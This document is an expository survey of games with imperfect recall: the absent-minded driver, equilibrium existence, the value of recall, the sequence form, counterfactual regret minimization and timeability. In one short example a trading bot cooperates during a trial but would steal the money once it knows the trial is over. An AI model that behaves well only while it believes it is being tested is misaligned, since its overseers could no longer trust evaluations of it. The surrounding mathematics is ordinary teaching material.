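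If he expects to keep driving on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options now compare as follows:

- **Exit:** 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5.
- **Drive on:** 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. In the earlier calculation, he wanted to switch because he could change his behavior at both exits at once.

In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this assumption plausible but see no reason why it must be the only one, since a driver who changes his mind now may expect to do the same at an identical exit a few minutes later. They also insist that a randomizing device is not always available. Without one, the approach of Aumann and colleagues selects no plan. A driver who plans to drive on would rather exit this once, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1. A driver who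 plans to exit knows that he is at the first exit and would rather drive on this once, since he would then leave at the second and get home.

Itzhak Gilboa proposed replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit, who take each other's behavior as given. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is the original plan, p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the new game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. It has an expected payoff of 2, which the driver himself can't achieve.

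Joseph Halpern proposed that the driver reconsider only at the first exit. The driver then assigns probability 1 to being at the first exit, and his original plan remains best. Piccione and Rubinstein find it odd that the driver should infer that he is at the first exit from wanting to change his plan, yet infer nothing from being content with it.

Beliefs at the exit are controversial too. The driver could divide the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on that trip, instead of counting visits. Under the best plan, he would then believe that he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. Driving on would be worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, which undermines the answer given by Aumann and colleagues. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this method also makes a player accept losing bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she acts once or twice, and she can't tell which action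 she is taking. Each time, somebody offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if she acts only once and costs $1 otherwise. She thinks the odds are even and accepts every time, so she either wins $1.10 or loses $2.

Replanning can also cause trouble without absentmindedness, when a player observes a chance event, acts, and later forgets the event. After observing it, she may want to change what she will do later. Pierpaolo Battigalli objected that she cannot, because her later self won't know about the change. Piccione and Rubinstein replied with the example of an officer who sees the battlefield and cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but may still be able to send the order to fire. They concluded that the absentminded driver's problem can reasonably be analyzed in several ways, because a game tree does not specify whether such changes of plan are possible.

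### A game with no Nash equilibrium

In games with an opponent, equilibrium can require the correlation that behavior strategies lack. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. With perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem implies that there is also one in behavior strategies. Wichardt's *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (2008) gives an example of a game without perfect recall that has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. Piccione and Rubinstein had already credited Isbell and Kuhn with noticing the problem.

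*Imperfect-Recall Games* presents a variant of Wichardt's game as a soccer penalty kick. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, but by then she has forgotten her first choice. If the choices differ, she misses. If they agree, she scores unless the goalkeeper has jumped to that side. Her payoff is 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise, and the goalkeeper's payoffs are the negatives of hers.

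Let p and q be the probabilities that she chooses left the first and second time, and let g be the probability that the goalkeeper jumps left. She scores with probability

pq(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 − q)g.

We can now go through every possible value of g:

- **g < 1/2.** The goalkeeper favors the right, so her only best reply is to choose left both times. But then he should always jump left, which contradicts g < 1/2.
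- **g > 1/2.** By the same argument, she always chooses right, and he should always jump right, which contradicts g > 1/2.
- **g = 1/2.** Left twice and right twice each score half the time. Any randomization at either decision sometimes produces different choices and scores less often. She must therefore choose one side for certain, and the goalkeeper should always jump to that side instead of mixing.

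So no equilibrium exists in behavior strategies. The natural candidate, in which everyone chooses each side half the time, fails because the shooter's expected payoff is 0 and she could raise it to 1 by always choosing left.

With mixed strategies, the game has an equilibrium in which the shooter draws "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability, the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time, and the shooter's expected payoff is 1. With behavior strategies, the shooter can guarantee herself only 0, while the lowest payoff the goalkeeper can hold her to is 1. Von Neumann's theorem that these two values are equal therefore fails for behavior strategies. Since a zero-sum game has an equilibrium only when they are equal, this game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies.

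*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos et al., 2025) describes a standard condition that rules out this failure. An equilibrium exists if each player's strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set and her payoff is a continuous and concave function of her own strategy. The shooter's payoff is not concave, because against a goalkeeper who jumps each way half the time, she scores with probability 1/2 if she always chooses the same side, but only 1/4 if she tosses a fair coin at each decision.

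The shooter forgets only her own action, so the game has A-loss recall, and even this mild kind of forgetting can eliminate every equilibrium. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives a condition for an equilibrium to exist in two-player games of this kind. Splitting each information set according to the players' sequences produces a new game in which their memories are restored. The original game has an equilibrium if and only if the new game has one in which each player behaves identically at all the parts of a split set. With her memory restored, the shooter must follow left with left and right with right, so her behavior differs between the two parts and the condition fails.

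### Treating each information set as a separate agent

Since a Nash equilibrium may not exist, several authors use a weaker solution concept. They assign each information set to a separate agent and give each agent its player's payoff. An equilibrium then requires only that no agent can gain by changing its action alone.

In the penalty game, the natural candidate now qualifies. If the shooter chooses left half the time at her second choice, her first choice makes no difference, and vice versa. She would gain by changing both choices together, but no single agent can change both. Similarly, if two partners both pick B, neither gains by switching alone, even though both picking A would give them a higher payoff.

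Absentmindedness raises the question of how much an agent controls, since it may act several times in one game. *Imperfect-Recall Games* distinguishes two versions, named after two theories of rational choice:

- **Evidential version.** The agent considers changing its behavior on every visit to the information set.
- **Causal version.** The agent considers changing its action on one visit and expects to follow the old strategy on any other. Aumann and colleagues reason about the driver in this way.

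For the driver, both give p = 2/3 when the evidential change is judged by its value at the start of the trip. In general, every Nash equilibrium meets the evidential condition, and every strategy profile that meets the evidential condition also meets the causal one. The two conditions are equivalent if no player is absentminded.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of the causal kind. Their running example adds a policeman to the driver's problem. He waits either at the first exit or farther along the highway, and a camera guarantees that he catches her at the second exit. The driver gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. If she drives on with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

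p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is concave in p only if q = 0, and mixing never beats her better pure strategy. But if she always does the same thing, the policeman knows where to wait, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. It has no evidential equilibrium either, because each player has only one information set, which makes the two notions equivalent.

A causal equilibrium does exist, but it can be a poor guide to what the driver should do. Suppose she always takes the first exit and the policeman always waits there. Driving past the first exit just once would not help, because she expects to take the second, where the camera would catch her. This is a causal equilibrium, even though she would certainly escape by driving past both exits.

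Lambert and colleagues accept that their solution suits only players who control just their immediate action. They suggest that mixed strategies with the usual equilibrium notions may fit better if a player can carry out a whole plan.

### The value of recall

How much does a player lose by forgetting? *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* measures this with a ratio:

value of recall = her payoff with perfect recall / her payoff in the original game.

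Payoffs must be nonnegative, and one must specify how people play, for example optimally or in the player's worst equilibrium. The paper gives a player perfect recall by splitting her information sets only as far as necessary, so that she remembers what she once knew but learns nothing new about the other players or chance.

The absentminded driver can earn 4/3. If he could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would get home every time and earn 4. The value of recall is the ratio of these payoffs, 3.

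For a single player who plays optimally, only absentmindedness and chance moves can make the ratio exceed 1. Without either, she can choose the best leaf in advance and follow a pure strategy that leads there. The paper proves an upper bound for each.

For absentmindedness, the bound on the value of recall depends on how likely a player is to reach a given leaf by randomizing. If she visits an information set n times on the way to leaf z and takes action a on k of those visits, then choosing a with probability k/n each time contributes a factor of (k/n)ᵏ. The coefficient α(z) is the product of these factors over all actions taken at information sets she visits more than once. Without chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1/α(z), where z is the leaf with the highest payoff. The driver has to drive on once and exit once to get home, so α = ½ · ½ = 1/4 and the bound is 4. His value of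 recall is only 3 because he can also earn something at the motel.

The bound is sometimes exact. Suppose a player must choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to win 1, but forgets everything between rounds. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin every round, which wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With perfect recall he wins for certain, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ.

For chance moves, the paper defines a number β(h) at each chance node h by summing over the outcomes at h. An outcome adds 1 if no chance move can follow it, and otherwise adds the largest β of any chance node below it. If the player is not absentminded, the value of recall is at most the largest β in the tree. For example, suppose a player sees one of n equally likely numbers and wins 1 if she names it twice. If she forgets the number after naming it once, she wins with probability 1/n, so remembering it multiplies her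 expected payoff by n, which equals the bound. For games with both chance moves and absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most the largest β(h) divided by the smallest α(z).

These bounds do not apply to games with opponents, where better memory can even hurt a player. In the paper's example, an investor can try out a trading bot before trusting it with her money. The bot can cooperate or cheat, and if it cheats during the trial, the game ends without it getting the money. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over does best by always cooperating, so she can trust it. A bot with perfect recall would cooperate during the trial and then steal the money. The investor anticipates this and declines to invest, which leaves both worse off. Depending on the payoffs, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero.

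Remembering more cannot hurt a single player who plays optimally, since she can ignore the extra information. But under the agent-by-agent solution, it can lower her payoff in the worst equilibrium. In one example, a player moves twice and earns 1 by going left both times. Without recall, this is the only equilibrium. With recall, she also has an equilibrium in which she goes right and then left and earns almost nothing. Going left first would not help, because she plans to go right after that. This bad plan is consistent with equilibrium because she never reaches the information set where she would carry it out.

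The paper rules out such equilibria by requiring her strategy to be a limit of nearly optimal strategies that try every action with some small probability. Under this requirement, perfect recall never makes a single player worse off, but a partial improvement in memory can. In another example, splitting one information set without fully restoring her memory creates a new, worse equilibrium that satisfies the requirement.

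## The sequence form and regret minimization: where perfect recall is used

Perfect recall also makes large games practical to solve by computer. The textbook method for a two-player zero-sum game lists every pure strategy of both players in a table, then finds maxmin strategies by linear programming, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. In Kuhn poker, the table has 27 rows for player 1, after merging duplicate strategies, and 64 columns for player 2, who has no duplicates because none of her choices makes another irrelevant. As the deck gets bigger, the table grows much faster than the game tree.

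Two methods avoid the table. The *sequence form* replaces pure strategies with sequences, which gives a linear program about as large as the tree. *Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) runs a small learning procedure at every information set. Both methods rely on perfect recall but not on timeability.

### One variable per sequence

A behavior strategy takes few numbers to specify, but the expected payoff isn't linear in them. If player 1 checks the queen with probability c and then calls a bet with probability d, her expected payoff contains the product c · d, and linear programming doesn't allow products of variables.

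The sequence form makes each such product a variable of its own. A *realization plan* x assigns to each of the player's sequences s the probability x(s) that she plays all its actions. Write s(I) for the sequence that leads to information set I, its *parent sequence*. The plan must satisfy

x(∅) = 1, x(s) ≥ 0, and Σ x(s(I), (I, a)) = x(s(I)) for every information set I, summed over the actions a at I.

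These equations work like a network of pipes in which the amount that flows into an information set also flows out of it. When player 1 holds the queen, they are

x(bet) + x(check) = 1,

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

The jack and the king each give two equations of the same form. Together with x(∅) = 1, she has seven equations in 13 variables, which leaves six free numbers, as many as a behavior strategy has.

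Every solution of the equations comes from a behavior strategy. Dividing x(check, call) by x(check) gives the probability of calling, as in the proof of Kuhn's theorem. If x(check) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the plan doesn't specify the later decision. For example, if a player's plan is to always bet the king, it doesn't specify what to do after checking it by mistake.

The payoffs go into a matrix A with a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2:

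A(s, t) = Σ p(z) · u₁(z), summed over the leaves z that the players reach by the sequences s and t.

If player 1 uses the plan x and player 2 uses the plan y, player 1's expected payoff is Σ x(s) · A(s, t) · y(t), summed over all pairs of sequences. For example, the entry of A for "queen, check, call" against "jack, bet after a check" is 1/6 · 2 = 1/3. In Kuhn poker each leaf has its own pair of sequences, so 30 of the 169 entries are nonzero.

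| | Pure strategies, player 1 | Pure strategies, player 2 | Sequences per player | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards | 27 | 64 | 13 | 30 |
| Thirteen cards | 1,594,323 | 67,108,864 | 53 | 780 |

The idea behind the sequence form goes back to Romanovsky's three-page Russian paper *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962), which English-speaking researchers overlooked for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) independently found an algorithm for games with perfect recall that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. They represented one player's strategies by sequences but kept the other player's pure strategies, so their linear program could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm had to generate as needed. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) used sequences for both players and gave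 the sequence form its name.

### The linear program and its dual

To find player 1's maxmin strategy, fix her plan x and consider how far player 2 can push down her payoff. Let v(J) be the least that his information set J, together with everything he does after it, can contribute to her expected payoff if he plays to reach J. For each action at J, let t be his sequence ending with that action. Then

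v(J) ≤ Σ x(s) · A(s, t) + Σ v(J′).

The first sum runs over player 1's sequences, and the second over player 2's information sets J′ with parent sequence t. The same expression with t = ∅ bounds v₀, the payoff player 1 can guarantee with x. The linear program maximizes v₀ over x and all the v's, subject to these inequalities and the equations for x. Player 2's minimization can be part of this maximization because linear programming duality pairs every minimization problem of this kind with a maximization problem that has the same optimal value.

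For Kuhn poker the program has 20 variables, seven equations and 13 inequalities, not counting the requirement that x be nonnegative. One optimal x is the strategy given earlier, in which she always checks, and calls with the queen one time in three. Player 2's information sets after a check contribute 1/3 with the jack, 0 with the queen and −7/18 with the king. His information sets after a bet contribute nothing, because she never bets. The sum is −1/18, the value of the game.

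The *dual* program finds player 2's strategy. It chooses his plan y and a number u(I) for each of player 1's information sets to make her best possible payoff u₀ as small as possible. The inequalities point the other way:

u(I) ≥ Σ A(s, t) · y(t) + Σ u(I′),

where s ends with an action at I, the first sum runs over player 2's sequences, and I′ runs over the information sets of player 1 that have s as their parent.

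Suppose player 1 has the queen and player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy. When player 1 faces a bet, folding and calling both contribute −2/9, so u = −2/9 at that information set. At her opening set, betting contributes −1/6. Checking contributes −1/9, which is the sum of 1/9 from the hands that end with a second check and −2/9 from the later decision. Checking is better, so u = −1/9 at the opening set. The opening sets for the jack and the king have u = −1/3 and u = 7/18, and the three opening values again add up to −1/18.

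Because the program is linear in x, it can also include restrictions on how a player may act. Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, consider a defender who wants to limit risk, or an opponent whose past play is partly known. They constrain the sequence weights x rather than behavior probabilities, because payoffs and the probability of reaching a situation are linear only in x. For example, limiting how often player 1 checks and then calls with the queen adds one linear inequality in x, whereas the same limit on a behavior strategy involves a product of two probabilities.

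For two players whose interests aren't opposed, the sequence form gives a slightly more complicated system that pivoting methods can solve. Etessami explains that finding an equilibrium is then as hard as finding one in an ordinary payoff table. But the sequence form avoids converting the tree into an exponentially large table first. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, by von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, reports computational experiments in which only the sequence form remained usable for larger games, because the table was too big even after merging duplicate strategies.

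### An information set with two parents

The payoff formula works without perfect recall, since every leaf has exactly one sequence for each player. But the flow equations require each information set to have a single parent sequence, which perfect recall guarantees. The dual program also needs perfect recall, because the value u(I′) of a later decision has to enter the inequalities for one particular earlier action.

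Consider the penalty kick, where the shooter chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again. Two sequences, "left" and "right", lead to her second information set. With separate variables for what she does after each, the flow equations are

x(left, left) + x(left, right) = x(left),

x(right, left) + x(right, right) = x(right).

But these describe a shooter who remembers. A forgetful one has to choose left with the same probability in both cases:

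x(left, left) / x(left) = x(right, left) / x(right).

Multiplying out and using the flow equations turns this into

x(left, left) · x(right, right) = x(left, right) · x(right, left).

This constraint isn't linear, and its solutions don't form a *convex* set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. "Always left" and "always right" both satisfy the equation, since each makes both sides zero. At their midpoint, x(left, left) and x(right, right) are both 1/2 and the other two variables are zero, so the left side of the equation is 1/4 and the right side is 0.

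The four variables add up to 1, so their values give a point in a tetrahedron whose corners are the shooter's pure strategies. Her behavior strategies form a saddle-shaped surface that passes through all four corners. A linear program can optimize over the tetrahedron, but its constraints can't restrict it to this surface.

Using a single variable for "left at the second choice", regardless of what came before, would avoid the ratios and make the constraints linear, but the variables would no longer determine the payoff. The shooter scores only if her two choices agree, and if she chooses left half the time at each decision, they might always agree or never agree. The product that was in the constraints would now be in the payoff.

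Dropping the ratio condition makes the program solve a different game. For the shooter, it returns her mixed equilibrium strategy, which she can use only if she is allowed to choose a complete plan at random before the game starts.

Even that would not help the poker player who forgets her card after checking. The relaxed program again gives her −1/18, which she can guarantee only by never calling with the jack, betting it with probability γ/3, and checking the queen and then calling with probability (1 + γ)/3. Because she has forgotten her card, any plan that calls after a check does so with every card. Such a plan must bet the jack to avoid calling with it, so these plans can have a total weight of at most γ/3, which is less than the (1 + γ)/3 that the queen requires.

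Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding what a forgetful player can guarantee is NP-hard, so a better choice of variables is unlikely to produce a small linear program for all such players. They also found that a forgetful player's best behavior strategy may require irrational probabilities, whereas a linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational optimal solution if it has an optimal solution at all.

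### Learning instead of solving

Linear programs become too large to solve well before games reach the size of real poker. Researchers used the sequence form on simplified versions of Texas Hold'em with about ten million positions each, while the two-player game with fixed bet sizes has nearly 10¹⁸. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR to handle larger games. CFR approaches an equilibrium through repeated play.

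A player's *regret* after T rounds is the difference between what her best fixed strategy would have earned and what she did earn, with her opponent's strategies unchanged:

R = max Σ [u₁(σ′, τₜ) − u₁(σₜ, τₜ)].

Here σₜ and τₜ are the players' strategies in round t, the sum runs over all rounds, and the maximum is over her strategies σ′.

In a zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose player 1 earned w per round on average and each player's regret per round is at most ε. No strategy of hers can earn more than w + ε against player 2's average strategy, since otherwise her regret would exceed ε. By the same argument for player 2, her average strategy earns at least w − ε against any strategy of his. So neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

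Strategies must be averaged in the sequence form. Suppose that in round 1 player 1 always checks the queen and folds to a bet. In round 2 she checks it with probability 1/3 and then always calls. Her average plan has x(check) = 2/3 and x(check, call) = 1/6, so it calls a bet with probability 1/4. Averaging the calling probabilities directly would give 1/2, because it ignores that she reached the decision less often in round 2. To average behavior strategies correctly, each round must be weighted by the probability that the player's own actions lead to the information set. Davis and colleagues point out that perfect recall makes this probability the same for every history in the set.

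### What each information set learns

CFR never searches for the best complete strategy. At each information set it compares actions by their *counterfactual value*. For player 1 and an action a at I, this is

v(I, a) = Σ π₋₁(h) · u₁(h, a), summed over the nodes h in I.

The weight π₋₁(h) is the probability that chance and player 2 make all their moves on the path to h. It leaves out the probabilities of player 1's own moves, as if she had been trying to reach h. The second factor, u₁(h, a), is her expected payoff if she takes a at h and everyone then follows the current strategies.

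In the first round of Kuhn poker, both players choose every action with probability 1/2. When player 1 has the queen and faces a bet, the nodes where player 2 has the jack and the king each have weight 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12. Folding is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6, and calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Her current mixture is worth −1/12. The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus that of the current mixture:

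| Decision with the queen | Action | Counterfactual value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Bet | 1/6 | +1/8 |
| Opening | Check | −1/12 | −1/8 |
| Facing a bet | Fold | −1/6 | −1/12 |
| Facing a bet | Call | 0 | +1/12 |

CFR adds up these regrets over the rounds and uses *regret matching* to choose actions in the next round. Each action's probability is proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

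Player 1 will therefore always bet the queen in round 2. This would have been right against a random opponent, but in equilibrium she never bets the queen. The strategy in a single round can be this far from equilibrium because the guarantee applies only to the average over rounds. Although she no longer checks the queen, CFR keeps adjusting how she would respond to a bet after checking, because counterfactual values don't include her own probability of reaching that decision.

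Regret matching keeps regret low at a single information set. Let k be the number of actions there and Δ the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The positive parts of the k regret totals form a vector. Each round's new regrets are orthogonal to this vector, because the current probabilities are proportional to its entries, so they increase its squared length by at most kΔ². After T rounds its length is at most Δ√(kT), which also bounds each action's total regret.

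### From local regret to total regret

Low regret at each information set is useful only if it implies low regret for the whole game. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that it does by working backward. Let R(I), the local regret at an information set I, be the largest total regret of any action there. Let G(I) be the most the player could have gained, in counterfactual value, by changing her play at I and at all her later information sets.

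1. A best change at I consists of some action a now and better play later. Its gain has two parts: what she would have gained from a with her later play unchanged, and what she would have gained from changing her later play.
2. The first part is at most R(I).
3. The second part comes from the information sets I′ she can reach next after a. The weight of reaching I, multiplied by the probability of moving on to I′ after a, equals the weight of reaching I′. Her possible gain there is therefore at most G(I′).
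4. It follows that G(I) ≤ R(I) + Σ G⁺(I′), where the sum runs over all her next information sets and the plus sign replaces negative values by zero.
5. Applying this inequality repeatedly from the last information sets to the first gives R ≤ Σ R⁺(I), summed over all her information sets.

In Kuhn poker, player 1's total regret is at most the sum of six local regrets, one for each card at the opening and one for each card when she faces a bet.

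Step 3 uses perfect recall. The two weights are equal only if every node in I′ lies below I and follows the same action a. If the player can also reach I′ by another action, G(I′) mixes situations that this change of plan would lead to with situations that it would not. Perfect recall appears in the published proof only after this step, to ensure that no information set is counted twice, but double counting alone would only loosen the bound.

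Combining the two bounds gives the convergence rate. If the player has n information sets with at most k actions each, then

R / T ≤ Δ · n · √k / √T.

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. For Kuhn poker, Δ = 4, n = 6 and k = 2, so the bound guarantees an average regret below one cent after about 11.5 million rounds, which is very loose for a game with 30 leaves. Zinkevich and colleagues tighten the bound for poker by using the fact that chance can deal only one hand at a time, so the weights of the information sets with the same betting history add up to at most 1. The bound then no longer depends on the number of cards, and 1.3 million rounds are enough for the same guarantee.

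CFR did much better in practice. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to a simplified two-player Texas Hold'em that groups similar hands but keeps 1.65 trillion positions, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. They sampled the cards in each iteration instead of walking through the whole tree. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent within the simplified game could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 from a player who always folds. Each group of hands also records the groups from earlier betting rounds, so the simplified game has perfect recall and the theorem applies to it.

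### How CFR gets stuck

In games with forgetting, regret matching still keeps the regret at each information set low. But Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) point out in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* that the sum of these local regrets no longer necessarily bounds the total regret.

The penalty kick shows that this can fail badly. In round 1 the shooter chooses each side with probability 1/2 at both decisions, and the goalkeeper jumps to each side with probability 1/2. At the shooter's second decision, choosing left is worth 1 if she chose left before, because she then scores half the time, and −1 if she chose right. These values add up to 0. Choosing right is also worth 1 in one case and −1 in the other, so neither action has any regret. Neither player can gain by changing any other single decision, so these strategies are an equilibrium when a separate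 agent controls each information set.

All local regrets are zero, so CFR repeats these strategies forever. The shooter earns 0 per round, but would have earned 1 by always choosing left. Her regret grows by 1 every round, whereas it would stay at zero if the inequality from step 5 held.

Counterfactual values ignore the player's own choices, which also matters here. Suppose the shooter initially chose left nine times out of ten. She should then choose left again, but CFR would still give both nodes of her second information set equal weight. With perfect recall the omission is harmless, because her own choices contribute the same factor to the probability of reaching each node in a set and so can't affect which action looks best.

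Lanctot and colleagues construct a game in which a player forgets a chance event instead of her own action. Player 1 learns something about a random draw and may pass or continue. If she continues, player 2, who sees everything, may also pass or continue. If both continue, player 1 forgets what she learned and must choose left or right. CFR changes the players' strategies only in the first two rounds, after which player 1 always passes. For one of the two things she can learn, she would profit by continuing and later choosing right, but changing any one decision alone would not help her. She therefore has the same positive regret in every later round.

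Despite these failures, CFR can still work when players forget. Lanctot and colleagues also prove regret bounds for some games with forgetting. Before anyone could explain why it worked, poker programmers had successfully used CFR on simplified versions of poker in which players forget.

### Solving a game that has no timetable

Neither derivation compares when different players move. Each flow equation involves only one player's sequences. The payoff matrix records which sequences the players used to reach a leaf, but not how their moves alternated. The CFR proof works backward through one player's information sets, which perfect recall already orders along every path.

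In matching pennies with a hidden order, a coin toss decides who chooses first, and neither player learns the result. Each player chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't.

Each player has one information set with three nodes: one where she goes first, and two where she goes second, after the other player has played heads or tails. Each player moves once, so the game has perfect recall. Like the guessing game of Jakobsen and colleagues, it has no exact timing because each information set would have to come before the other.

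The sequences of each player are ∅, "heads" and "tails". The tree has eight leaves but only four pairs of nonempty sequences, because each pair of choices can occur in either order. The entry for two heads is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1, and the complete matrix is that of ordinary matching pennies:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1 | −1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1 | 1 |

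Player 1's linear program is to maximize v subject to

x(heads) + x(tails) = 1, x(heads) ≥ 0, x(tails) ≥ 0,

v ≤ x(heads) − x(tails),

v ≤ −x(heads) + x(tails).

The solution is x(heads) = x(tails) = 1/2 with v = 0, so she should toss a fair coin.

The order can also affect the payoffs. Suppose two heads pay player 1 three times as much if she chose first. The entry for two heads becomes ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2, and the first inequality changes to v ≤ 2x(heads) − x(tails). The solution is now x(heads) = 2/5 and v = 1/5. Player 2 should also choose heads with probability 2/5.

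CFR handles this version just as easily. In the first round, player 1's node as first mover has weight 1/2, and her two nodes as second mover have weight 1/4 each. Choosing heads is worth 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 − 1/4 · 1 = 1/2, and choosing tails is worth 0. Her current mixture is worth 1/4, so heads has a regret of +1/4. The three nodes lie at different depths, but this doesn't affect the calculation. Only a program that tried to put both players' information sets in a single chronological list would fail.

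Some accounts of these methods nevertheless assume timeability. Kovařík and colleagues restate both methods in a framework where every game has perfect recall and a common clock. Carminati and colleagues also restrict their paper to timeable games, but attribute the sequence form and the convergence of CFR to perfect recall alone.

The solution applies to the game as drawn, whether or not anyone could play it that way. If the players in the version with the triple payoff could tell from a clock who went first, they would face one of two different games. Player 1 could expect 1/3 when she went first and 0 when player 2 did, for an average of 1/6 instead of the 1/5 that the linear program gives.

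## Timeability: the definition and how to test for it

Linear programs and CFR can solve a game whose moves have no common order, but anyone who wants to run that game with real players has to ask for each move at some particular time. An *exact timing* is a schedule that does this without giving anything away. It labels every node h of the tree with a time t(h) ≥ 0 so that

- t(h′) ≥ t(h) + 1 whenever h′ directly follows h, and
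- t(h) = t(h′) whenever h and h′ belong to the same information set.

A game is *timeable* if it has an exact timing. The first condition keeps successive moves at least one unit apart. The second gives every node in an information set the same time, so a player who knows the whole schedule and looks at a clock learns at most which information set she is in, which she already knows. With perfect recall, the times of her earlier moves don't help her either, because every node in the set follows the same sequence of her earlier information sets. The times can always be whole numbers, because rounding them all down preserves both conditions.

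In the coin game of Jakobsen and colleagues, each player has one information set, where she guesses whether she moved first. Let t₁ and t₂ be the times of player 1's and player 2's information sets. If the coin falls heads, player 1 moves first, so t₂ ≥ t₁ + 1. If it falls tails, player 2 moves first, so t₁ ≥ t₂ + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so the game has no exact timing.

A small change makes the game timeable. Suppose player 1 moves first if the coin lands heads and doesn't move if it lands tails, while player 2 moves in either case without knowing the result. The organizer can reserve time 1 for player 1 and time 2 for player 2, so that nothing happens at time 1 after tails. If the organizer instead scheduled one move per time unit with no gaps, player 2 would move at time 1 after tails and at time 2 after heads, and could infer the result from a clock.

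In a finite tree, the minimum gap of one between moves only sets the unit of time, since one can scale up any labelling that increases along every edge until each increase is at least one. In an infinite tree, the gap matters. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a player who can keep eating cookies for as long as she keeps rolling sixes. If her opponent moves next without knowing how many she ate, his information set must have a time later than all her possible moves, and no such time exists. They consider this failure more benign than a circular order, because without the minimum gap, her moves could be at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and his at time 2.

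### Could both players move at once?

In the coin game, the organizer could toss the coin and ask both players to guess at the same time instead of one after the other. Neither sees the other's guess, so this would not change their chances.

Jakobsen and colleagues answer this proposal with another version of the game, in which whoever moves second guesses only if the first guess was right. The organizer now has to hear one guess before she knows whether to ask for the other. The information sets still have no common order, because player 1 moves before player 2 in some plays and after him in others.

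The organizer could ask both players anyway and discard the second answer when the first was wrong. Expected payoffs would stay the same, but the players would lose information they have in the tree. Suppose player 2 says "first" half the time. In the tree, player 1 moves first with probability 1/2 and moves second, after player 2 guesses right, with probability 1/4. So when she is asked, she can conclude that she is first with probability 2/3. If the organizer always asks both, she learns nothing from being asked and can only state what she would do if her answer counted.

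She is then submitting a plan instead of making a move. Jakobsen and colleagues exclude this by requiring time to pass between successive moves. They point out that if players could hand in complete plans before the game, they could also play games with imperfect recall. For example, the poker player who is supposed to forget her card could write down in advance that she will call any bet after checking.

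Timeability is thus a property of the tree as drawn. Matching pennies with a hidden order has the same payoff matrix as ordinary matching pennies, but only the ordinary game is timeable.

### Looking for a cycle

Jakobsen and colleagues prove a theorem that turns the definition into a test. Treat each chance node and each leaf as a set of its own. For a finite game, the following are then equivalent:

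1. The game has an exact timing.
2. One can draw the tree so that every node lies below its parent, and two nodes lie at the same height exactly when they belong to the same set.
3. If one merges each set into a single point and keeps the edges as arrows, the resulting graph has no directed cycle.

The first statement implies the second. Given an exact timing in whole numbers, we can number the sets from 1 to q and draw each node of set i at a distance of t + i/q below the top of the page, where t is the node's time. The added fractions differ by less than one, so every edge still points downward and different sets are at different heights.

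The third statement follows from the second because every arrow in the merged graph leads downward, so no path along the arrows can return to its starting point.

Finally, suppose the merged graph has no cycle. Then we can number its points with integers so that every arrow goes from a smaller number to a larger one. If each node gets the number of its set, the numbers rise by at least one along every edge and agree within each set, so they form an exact timing.

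Jakobsen and colleagues expect people to find the drawing most useful for small trees, while a computer can easily check for cycles. A standard procedure finds either a timing or a cycle:

1. Make a point for each information set and each chance node. Leave out the leaves, since nothing follows them and they can't lie on a cycle.
2. For every edge of the tree that doesn't end in a leaf, draw an arrow between the corresponding points, unless it is already there.
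3. Pick a point with no remaining incoming arrows. Its time is 0 if it never had any, and otherwise one more than the latest time among the points that had arrows to it. Delete the point with its outgoing arrows and repeat.
4. If every point gets a time, these times are an exact timing. If some points remain and each has an incoming arrow, the graph has a cycle, because anyone who follows the arrows backward must eventually come to the same point twice.

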